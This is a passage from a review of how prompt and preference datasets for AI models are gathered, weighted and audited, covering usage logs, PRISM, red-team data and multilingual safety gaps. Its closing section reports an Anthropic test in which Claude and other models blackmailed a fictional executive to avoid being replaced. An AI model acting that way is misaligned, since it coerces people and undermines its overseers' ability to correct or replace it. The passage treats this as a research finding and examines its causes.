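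Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages, against 19.9% for coding help in ShareGPT. Some of that difference must come from who used the extension. Chatterji and colleagues also suggest that technical help declined within their own data because programmers moved to coding agents and other products outside ChatGPT. A developer who looked only at chat logs could wrongly conclude that people had lost interest in code.

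Total messages grew more than fivefold over the year, so writing requests more than tripled and requests for technical help roughly doubled, even though both fell as a share of the total. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of the total, but at June 2025 volume that was about 50 million a day.

OpenAI's later figures continue some of these trends. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media were the fastest-growing use and accounted for 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026, though guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, whereas the ShareGPT study covered only English. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that written and visual materials were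 still the most common work request in early 2026 but made up a smaller share as more specialized tasks grew. Health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work requests.

Anthropic publishes the same kind of figures for its Claude models in its Economic Index, but they look quite different. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (2026), matched conversations to a US government list of work tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, accounted for 34% of use on the Claude website in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% that March. Teaching and coursework had risen to 15%, from 9% in January 2025. Office and administrative work had grown to 13% of use through the programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

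The March edition, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), reports that personal use of the website rose from 35% to 42% in the three months to February 2026, while the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. In the programming interface, automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share.

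People use different assistants for different tasks, so no single prompt collection can match the use of all of them. A collection with the right proportion of code for Claude would have several times too much for consumer ChatGPT.

### How a collection from 2023 ages

The topic figures for ChatGPT start in mid-2024 and those for Claude in January 2025, so any comparison with 2023 has to rely on sources like ShareGPT. Within that limit, the clearest growth has been in looking things up, working with images, making personal and everyday requests, and handing work over to agents.

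Part of this is a change in proportions. Suppose a developer had built a collection that matched ChatGPT's topics perfectly in July 2024. From the table, writing and technical help lost 19 percentage points over the following year and other topics gained them, so nearly a fifth of the prompts would have belonged to the wrong topics by mid-2025. That is easy to correct without writing anything new. The developer can weight each topic $k$ by

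$$w_k=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(k)}{p_{\text{old}}(k)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}(k)$ is the topic's share of the collection and $p_{\text{new}}(k)$ its share of current use. Information-seeking prompts would get a weight of $24/14\approx1.7$ and writing prompts $24/36\approx0.67$. The method breaks down when $p_{\text{old}}(k)$ is zero. A text-only collection from 2023 has no pictures to analyze, and no weight will supply them.

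Changes within a task are harder to see. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had already appeared in earlier ones. But the government list of tasks describes jobs that people did before these models existed, so Anthropic's classifier would put a new way of doing a job in the old category. An old collection may therefore need more than a reweighting of its tasks.

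The June edition, Anthropic (2026), shows that people can delegate different amounts to Claude on the same kind of task. A year earlier, most use of Claude was conversation, but by June sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that Claude carried out with tools. The researchers compared ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with Claude Code, its coding agent, and rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

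For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Over several rounds, the user can correct the tone, the length or a doubtful fact, but with a single prompt the model has to settle all of these itself. A labeler in 2023 could easily have written "write a blog post about our new product", and those words would still suit either setting. But the old prompt didn't come with a folder of files or tools, or leave the model to make so many of the user's decisions.

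What users ask for also changes from day to day. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Prompts collected in a single week will reflect that week's concerns, however large the sample.

We don't yet know how much harm it does when a prompt collection ages. None of these studies trained a model on an old collection and tested it on newer use, and a model can handle many requests that its training prompts never included. Reweighting and fresh logs should correct much of the drift in topics, but they help less just after a product changes. For example, image requests on ChatGPT spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Logs from before the release would have contained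 relatively few of these requests, much as GPT-3's logs contained few instructions.

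## PRISM and Anthropic's early preference data: who writes the prompts and about what

A developer who pays people for preference data can choose the people and suggest topics, whereas usage logs come from whoever happens to use a product. Anthropic's first large preference dataset came mostly from a few dozen crowdworkers, who largely picked their own topics. PRISM, a dataset from a team led by Oxford researchers, came from 1,500 people around the world, who had to raise some controversial subjects.

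### Anthropic's regular crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe two versions of the same task in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn of a chat, a worker wrote a message, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful response. In the other version, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The helpfulness version produced about 118,000 comparisons and the other about 44,000, from very roughly 40,000 conversations in all.

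About 80% of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and most of the rest came from the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, Anthropic found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. It checked how sophisticated and varied their conversations were and kept a selected group. Together with the Upwork hires, this group numbered about 30. If 20 people wrote 80% of the finished dataset, each would have held around 1,600 conversations on average. Of the 28 regulars who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44 and none was over 54.

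Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light quality control, though 30 people is a small group for that purpose. They describe the resulting topics only in general terms, such as answering questions, editing documents, and discussing plans and decisions. They also discouraged repetition, and they suspect that this led experienced workers to more esoteric conversations, so open instructions don't necessarily produce typical requests.

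Some of the ideas came from Anthropic's staff. Partway through the project, they sent the regulars a list of things to try, such as having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper or questioning it about a long document. The list also included nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. OpenAI's researchers suspected that questions with false premises, like this one, were too rare in InstructGPT's training prompts. When Bai and colleagues gave their trained model the InstructGPT paper's question about eating socks after meditating, it replied that this wasn't important, but then made up an internet meme to explain the question. It also rejected the premise of "Why aren't birds real?" These answers are only weak evidence that the suggestion worked, because the two companies' models differed in much more than their prompts,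 and OpenAI had probably picked its example to show a failure.

The workers' choices also affected later prompts, since helpful conversations continued from the better response and harmful ones from the worse. The data therefore presumably contained few conversations in which a user kept pushing for something harmful after the assistant had responded well. Bai and colleagues believe continuing the two kinds of conversation differently made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that other developers have workers mostly pick the better response in both kinds.

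### PRISM's three kinds of conversation

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They included samples roughly matched to the UK and US populations by age, gender and ethnicity. Over a month in late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, typically six each. In the first turn, they rated responses from up to four models, then continued with the model they rated highest.

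The researchers asked each person for two conversations of each of these types:

- **Unguided:** anything the person liked.
- **Values guided:** something important to the person, perhaps about work, religion, family, politics or culture.
- **Controversy guided:** something that people in the person's community, culture or country would disagree about.

Kirk and colleagues computed an embedding of each opening prompt and automatically grouped similar prompts. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics. The type of conversation was significantly related to every topic except climate change. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender identity, and Israel and Palestine. Values-guided ones were more often about relationships, religion and looking for a job, and unguided ones about recipes, travel and popular culture.

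The writer's identity had less effect on the choice of topic. PRISM estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the chance of raising each topic, holding the type of conversation fixed. About 11% of these estimates were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men did, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. People from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

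Kirk and colleagues also looked at much smaller groups of nearly identical prompts. In 84% of these groups, the writers were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. One group of prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

This suggests that a developer who wants more prompts about contested subjects should ask for them rather than rely on a more diverse set of writers to raise them unasked. But the study may understate how much writers differ. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. With so many small groups, some real differences would not reach statistical significance. Broad topics can also hide differences, since questions about abortion law in Texas and in Poland could be put in the same cluster. And 30% of the prompts fitted no topic,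 and rare subjects would tend to be among them.

The collection period probably affected the topics too. It began about six weeks after the October 2023 attack on Israel that started the war in Gaza, so Israel and Palestine would presumably have come up less often a year earlier.

### What a reward model learns about topics nobody raised

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe preference data as the product of three steps. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the responses and $\ell$ for the judgment of which is better, the probability of a given example is

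$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A,y_B\mid x)\cdot\Pr(\ell\mid x,y_A,y_B).$$

Someone writes a prompt, one or more models produce two responses, and someone judges them. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others go well. If nobody asks about abortion, $\Pr(x)$ is zero for every prompt on the subject, and the data contain no judgments about it, however well the judges represent the public. If people ask but both responses decline to answer, the judges cannot show which answer they would have preferred. If the responses differ but all the judges are young Americans, the reward model will learn what young Americans prefer.

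More judgments on other topics don't directly make up for a missing prompt. A thousand comparisons about recipes show which recipes people prefer, but a reward model trained only on those comparisons would have to score answers to a question about abortion by their resemblance to the recipe answers.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmfulness comparisons, and vice versa. One likely reason is that a reward model trained only on innocent requests would rate a detailed plan for robbing a bank as a helpful answer. Training on both sets fixed most of the problem, particularly in larger models. However, the workers had judged the two sets by different standards, so the missing prompts may not explain the whole failure.

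### More prompts or more responses to each

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between judgments on new prompts and more judgments on old ones. OpenAI ranked several responses to each InstructGPT prompt, while Meta collected only two responses per prompt for its Llama 2 models to cover more prompts. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared the two approaches directly using Anthropic's data.

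Each of Anthropic's prompts came with two responses. Song and colleagues added two more from other language models, then had a reward model rank all four. Counting each ranked response as one annotation, they built training sets of 48,000 annotations each: 24,000 prompts with two responses, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. They also built sets with an eighth as many annotations. They fine-tuned OPT (1.3 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion) using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the top-ranked response, while preference ranking optimization (PRO) also trained the model to favor each response over those ranked below it. A second reward model scored the fine-tuned models' responses to test prompts from the same dataset.

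| Model and method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, SFT | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| OPT, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| LLaMA, SFT | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| LLaMA, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |

Four responses per prompt beat two by 1.25 to 2.43 points in all 12 of the study's comparisons, including those at the smaller budget and those that scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Adding prompts also helped, but less. OPT trained with PRO on 12,000 prompts with two responses each scored 52.78. Doubling the number of prompts raised the score to 53.78, while doubling the responses per prompt instead raised it to 55.30. GPT-4 also favored more responses per prompt when it judged the LLaMA models.

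The result is weaker evidence against collecting new prompts than it looks. The added prompts and the test prompts all came from the same dataset, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when added prompts cover a subject the collection had lacked. The extra responses, which no person judged, also had an advantage. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, and the reward models that picked it and scored the final results came from the same open project, so they probably shared some preferences.

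Song and colleagues also proposed a measure of prompt diversity,

$$d=r_{\text{unique}}\times m^{p}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, and $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of distinct pairs of neighboring tokens divided by the total number of pairs. The exponent $p$ makes each additional prompt add less than the one before. They set $p$ to 0.5 for this dataset, so quadrupling the number of prompts at most doubles $d$, and repeated wording reduces the gain further. One set of 12,000 prompts had a diversity of 18.86. Since $\sqrt{12{,}000}\approx109.5$, about 17% of its token pairs were distinct.

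Across training sets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, scores rose almost linearly with $d$. The fit was much closer than with the raw number of prompts, partly because the researchers could choose $p$ to suit the data. A better test is whether the measure helps to pick prompts. Song and colleagues added 6,000 prompts to an initial 6,000, either at random or by choosing those that shared the fewest token pairs with a few existing prompts. The second method raised diversity to 19.75 and improved the score in five of six comparisons, with a small average gain of about a quarter of a point across all six. Like most diversity measures, this one would not help to find a missing subject.

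### Community Alignment: the same prompts with different responses

More responses help only if they differ in ways people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. To address this, it introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The figures below for Anthropic's comparisons are for the public version of its data, which is slightly larger than the version in the original paper.

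| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | about 30 regulars, over 100 others | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | unknown | 6 | 26 |

In Community Alignment, the researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, to see how people differ over the same prompt, and annotators wrote the rest, to bring the data closer to real use. Annotators also wrote all the later messages. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so more than 25,000 judgments cover only those prompts. Spreading the judgments over more prompts would have given broader coverage, but the researchers needed the overlap to separate differences between people from differences between their questions.

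Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. People within each country differed widely in whether they preferred responses with traditional or secular values, and responses that emphasized security or self-expression. The default English responses of 21 models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

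The researchers then kept PRISM's opening prompts and changed only the responses. GPT-4o simulated a judge who always favored one kind of value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, hardly moved toward that value. The researchers then had a single model write four responses at once that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on these responses beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the prompts were the same throughout, more prompts of that kind would probably not have solved the problem.

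Movva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It finds recurring differences between paired responses, has a language model describe each one, and estimates how much it changes a response's chance of being preferred. They report that annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to hold values-guided conversations. But the responses in PRISM differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in what they recommended.

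Movva and colleagues also found a problem that comes from the prompts. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. Someone who wants a cheap hotel near the station may well reject a paragraph on eco-lodges. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Asking the model for "diverse values" probably produced many of these digressions. A reward model trained on these judgments could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it. The judgments were reasonable, but the data had too few prompts for which sustainability was relevant.

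### When the judgments are the problem

It is often hard to tell whether a difference between two groups' rankings comes from their prompts or their judgments. In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models changed with both the raters and the type of conversation. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Zephyr, an open model, did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. So if people in two regions ask about different things, their rankings could differ even if they would agree about every response.

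Comparing people who raised the same question removes most of this ambiguity. Kirk and colleagues found that participants still disagreed about responses to nearly identical prompts, so some of the disagreement must come from how people judge responses. They also simulated letting a sample of people choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be less satisfied with the result, and collecting more prompts from the same men would not change that.

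Anthropic's researchers also often disagreed with the crowdworkers about which response was better. On about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the comparisons were presumably close calls, but with this much disagreement, a reward model trained on one group's choices will often rank responses differently from the other group.

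The clearest case comes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots and vote for the better response. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that voters often preferred the unsafe alternative. In Anthropic's data, however, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A reward model trained on LMArena's votes scored the safe response highest on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes that most strongly showed the preference against refusals. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the rest of the benchmark barely changed. They added no prompts, because LMArena's users had already supplied plenty of harmful requests.

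## Open safety datasets: a review of 144 collections and an audit by language

Unlike LMArena, which gets harmful requests from visitors to its site, safety researchers mostly write their own and publish them as open datasets, which anyone can use to test or train a model. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 such datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024.

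### Finding and sorting the datasets

The team began in January 2024 with a website listing 44 datasets it already knew about. It publicized the site on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. The team then followed the references in the papers on those 95 datasets, repeated this for each new paper it found, and added another 49 datasets. Keyword search would have worked badly because the obvious terms return thousands of papers and still miss datasets whose papers never mention safety.

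The review covers text datasets that anyone can download. It defines safety broadly to include social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, flattery of the user and moral values. For each dataset, the team recorded 23 facts, such as who wrote the entries and what they were for.

| Feature | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 113 of 144 | 78.5% |
| Meant only for evaluation | 112 of 144 | 77.8% |
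| Written by hand | 70 of 144 | 48.6% |
| Expanded from human-written templates | 26 of 144 | 18.1% |
| Written entirely by language models | 21 of 102 from 2023 and 2024 | 20.6% |
| Wholly or partly taken from older datasets | 34 of 59 from 2024 | 57.6% |

These figures are counts of datasets, and even a large dataset can cover very little. HolisticBias, a test of social bias, has about 460,000 entries, but they all come from combining 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people.

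In most of the hand-written datasets, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the same people decided what counts as a danger and invented the examples. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between people and models. In the closest substitutes, crowdworkers or contest entrants talk to a model more freely, as PRISM's participants did. Röttger and colleagues also point to the recent growth in datasets that imitate determined attackers. Those datasets offer little evidence about vulnerable people who mean no harm, such as a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for a diet plan.

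Without natural conversations, a test can show how often a model fails on each kind of request but not how often people make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest combining the two:

$$\text{failures per prompt in use}\approx(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real prompts}.$$

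The paper takes refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from a benchmark, and the shares of real prompts from WildChat. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, which made up 0.05% of WildChat, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. The formula gives about one failure in 90,000 prompts for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. These rates don't measure harm, and a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than a great many explicit stories.

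The emphasis on evaluation limits the use of these datasets for training. Only six of the 144 consist of good exchanges that researchers collected for training. A developer can write responses to test prompts and train a model on them, but the test is then no longer fair.

Outsiders also can't tell how closely companies' private datasets resemble the public ones. Röttger and colleagues checked the release papers of 29 leading models from mid-2024 and earlier. Sixteen reported safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in any of these papers. Companies may have filled some of the gaps in the public datasets with private data.

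### Who wrote Anthropic's red-team data

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's red teaming, in which 324 US crowdworkers attempted 38,961 attacks. This work supplied the harmfulness comparisons in Anthropic's early preference data.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts, or around 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a fill-in-the-blank sentence to produce many entries with little thought. Adjusting for the most prolific workers didn't change the researchers' conclusions about which models were hardest to attack, which is reassuring about that comparison, but the lack of variety in topics remains.

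The workers chose their own topics, starting from a short list of examples, and Anthropic encouraged them to stick to topics they could tolerate. Reviewers later labeled 1,000 of the conversations by type of harm. The most common types were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Self-harm, child abuse, sexual exploitation and terrorism were less common. Insults are easy to think of and require no expertise, while the rarer subjects are upsetting, and InstructGPT's labelers seem to have avoided them too. Letting workers avoid these subjects was humane, but it probably left the data with fewer examples of some of the most serious harms.

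The common topics weren't necessarily the model's weak points. Among the five most common types, attempts involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The researchers found no attempts to obtain harmful programs, even though the models had trained partly on computer code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, also found kinds of failure that the dataset doesn't contain. Ganguli and colleagues suggest involving more specialists and combining open-ended attempts with a list of harms to cover.

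### How reuse inflates the count

These habits can carry over into later datasets. QHarm, for instance, consists entirely of prompts from Anthropic's early harmlessness data. In 2023, 10 of the 43 new datasets in *SafetyPrompts* reused older material. In 2024, 34 of 59 did, and 10 of those contained nothing else. The number of new datasets rose by 37%, but the number with only original material fell from 33 to 25.

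Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the field is maturing, and there is something to that. Other researchers have already examined the older prompts, results are easier to compare, and nobody has to write fresh examples of abuse. But the list of datasets now grows faster than the material in them. If $A$ and $B$ are two sets of prompts, the number of distinct prompts is

$$|A\cup B|=|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|.$$

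Suppose dataset $A$ has 1,000 prompts, and dataset $B$ takes 500 of them and adds 100 new ones. A catalogue would list two datasets with 1,600 prompts in total, but only 1,100 of those are distinct. If the 100 additions just reword the others, $B$ covers no new kind of harm. Ten datasets like $B$ would still not cover any subject that $A$'s writers avoided, and testing a model on all ten would mostly repeat the same test.

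Reuse can also carry test prompts into training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a safety training corpus with three common tests. In one of them, BeaverTails, 196 of the 1,000 prompts overlapped with the corpus, including 185 exact matches. The researchers dropped the overlapping prompts from their results. The other two tests hardly overlapped with the corpus, so contamination depends heavily on which datasets a developer combines.

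Newer datasets sometimes cover different harms. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts in five recent benchmarks by meaning and found six clusters of harm, which the benchmarks covered unevenly. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, so a test that used both would cover more harms.

### Hausa, Swahili and French

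A dataset listed as covering 14 languages may contain good material in some and very little in others. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore assessed each language in a dataset separately, calling each one a "slice". They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with little, moderate and abundant data, though some researchers would put Swahili in the lowest group.

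The audit covered 21 resources containing 25 language slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, the auditors filled in 31 fields, including who wrote the entries, whether native speakers had reviewed them, and which harms the entries covered. They checked their answers against the methods and tables in each resource's paper, the dataset's documentation and, where possible, the released files.

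The audit by language found problems that the datasets' headline descriptions do not show. The paper for TukaBench, a safety benchmark for African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has 300. Only six of the 25 language slices included a figure for annotator agreement in that language.

UbuntuGuard, another African benchmark, allows a more controlled comparison because it put Hausa and Swahili through the same process. It translated policy documents and conversations by machine, scored the translations, and set 70 as the minimum acceptable score. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa ones scored 66.37, below the minimum, but UbuntuGuard released them anyway. Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was specific to the policy documents and looks fixable.

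The auditors also compared coverage of six kinds of harm. In the table below, "native" means that people wrote the material in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translations | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
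| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translations | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Self-harm is the most worrying gap because people often refer to it indirectly, through idiom or euphemism, and prompts translated from English are likely to miss the local expressions. Coverage also depends on more than the amount of text available in a language. In the misinformation row, Swahili has native material because researchers built a dataset around an election, while French has none in this sample.

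Swahili has more slices than French partly because four of its datasets share tweets. The largest contains 101,014 items merged from three earlier collections, and another relabels text from the same three. Onuoha and colleagues warn that counting the largest as new material would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. But by the audit's figures, the other three datasets hold only about 30,000 Swahili items in total, so most of the largest one probably appears in none of them. The largest dataset's labels concern political hate speech, so the extra tweets don't fill the gap in self-harm data.

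In the audit, one person rated each slice, nobody measured how consistent the ratings were, and the search wasn't exhaustive. The paper says it dropped an unreleased Hausa dataset but still counts it among the seven Hausa slices. These problems make the severity ratings less reliable than simple facts such as how many prompts a release contains.

### Do these gaps make models less safe?

Models seem to behave less safely in some of these languages. The audit cites LSR, a benchmark by Godwin Faruna, in which models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Hausa. LSR has only 14 requests per language, so each request accounts for about seven percentage points. No native speaker independently reviewed the requests.

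In their main argument, Onuoha and colleagues connect unsafe responses in longer conversations to a shortage of native multi-turn data. Deng and colleagues had found that a 2023 model gave unsafe responses to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test on 2026 models, they found that developers had largely fixed failures on single messages, but that in multi-turn conversations the models still gave harmful responses between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Most of the native Hausa and Swahili material consists of single messages, and the only multi-turn material within the audit's definition of safety was synthetic and machine-translated.

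They describe this as a correspondence rather than proof of cause, since they don't know what companies train on. Even a correspondence seems too strong a claim, because they report that multi-turn failures in these languages are about as common as in English, which has far more safety data. A shortage of Hausa and Swahili prompts therefore can't be the main explanation for these failures. Models also improved on single messages even though public datasets still had no native prompts about self-harm in either language.

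Pretraining may affect safety in low-resource languages more than safety prompts do. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, several of which trace weak safety in these languages to how little of the base model's training text was in them. Shen and colleagues, for example, found that alignment training improved safety mainly in languages already well represented in pretraining. If that holds generally, training a model on thousands of Hausa safety prompts might not improve its safety in Hausa much if its pretraining included very little of the language.

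Experiments that change the data are better evidence, although many of them involve guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts or responses. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, in which a guard model was trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages. The model did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on. The LionGuard 2 team found that adding carelessly translated examples made their classifier for Singapore worse. These results suggest that better local data can help, at least with screening, but it is still unknown how much of the difference in assistants' behavior comes from missing safety prompts.

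### Which gaps have narrowed since 2024

Coverage has improved most clearly for Asian languages. Lemofouet and colleagues list new benchmarks built around local harms in Indonesia, Kazakhstan, and South and Southeast Asia. African languages have gained a few benchmarks, including UbuntuGuard and LSR, but remain well behind. Translation is still the main way to make datasets.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) also found that research had grown noticeably from late 2023. The review covered 43 papers published up to June 2025, and its datasets included 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while only 8% included any from the group with almost no digital text.

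More work on other languages doesn't necessarily reduce the dominance of English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks released from 2018 to 2026, and 165 of them (85%) were only in English. The share in *SafetyPrompts* was 78.5%, but the two reviews used different inclusion criteria, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

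There is little sign of a shift from testing toward training. Solanke classed 170 of the 195 benchmarks (87%) as evaluation only. However, counting datasets may understate the supply of training material, because a few training sets are very large. PolyGuardMix, which is used to train guard models, has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, not including Hausa or Swahili.

Tests of tool use have multiplied, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 40 published by March 2026. Some newer datasets draw on real conversations with chatbots, including a multilingual one from the PolyGuardMix team. But 170 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues tested only risks their designers had defined in advance, and only 72 stated which risks they covered and which they left out.

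## Claude 4: safety training on chat prompts and failures in tool use

In May 2026, Anthropic traced a widely reported failure of its Claude 4 models to a gap in its training prompts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the models' safety training had used chat prompts, while the failure appeared in tests that gave the models tools. They tried several remedies, and some of the results don't fit the idea that the missing prompts were the main problem.

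### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* exposed the failure by testing 16 models from several companies in simulations built to provoke it. In the best-known scenario, the model played "Alex", an AI that handled email at a fictional company, could send messages without anyone's approval, and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the company's emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals.

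Nobody asked the models to do anything harmful, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 79. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, so the problem wasn't limited to Anthropic's data. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's rate only to 37%.

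These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often and had removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. Placing the affair so close to the shutdown notice may also have prompted the models to use the affair. Anthropic knew of no such case outside its simulations.

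### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training for helpful, honest and harmless behavior might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

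Anthropic's researchers now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data with no tool use. That had worked while people used Claude mostly for chat.

Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, describes a scaled-down run of its alignment training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and leveled off early, whereas it should have risen if the training had been rewarding blackmail. In another experiment, the team prepared four versions of a small model and trained each with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved remained so, and even the least prepared one improved.

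This is decent evidence against the first explanation but much weaker evidence against the second, because both experiments used safety-related training and so couldn't show what a large amount of coding practice does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment that comes closer, in which researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training. Scores on the chat-based alignment tests rose as reinforcement learning went on, except on a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's. That doesn't show that coding practice causes blackmail, but it leaves the second explanation more open than Kutasov and colleagues suggest.

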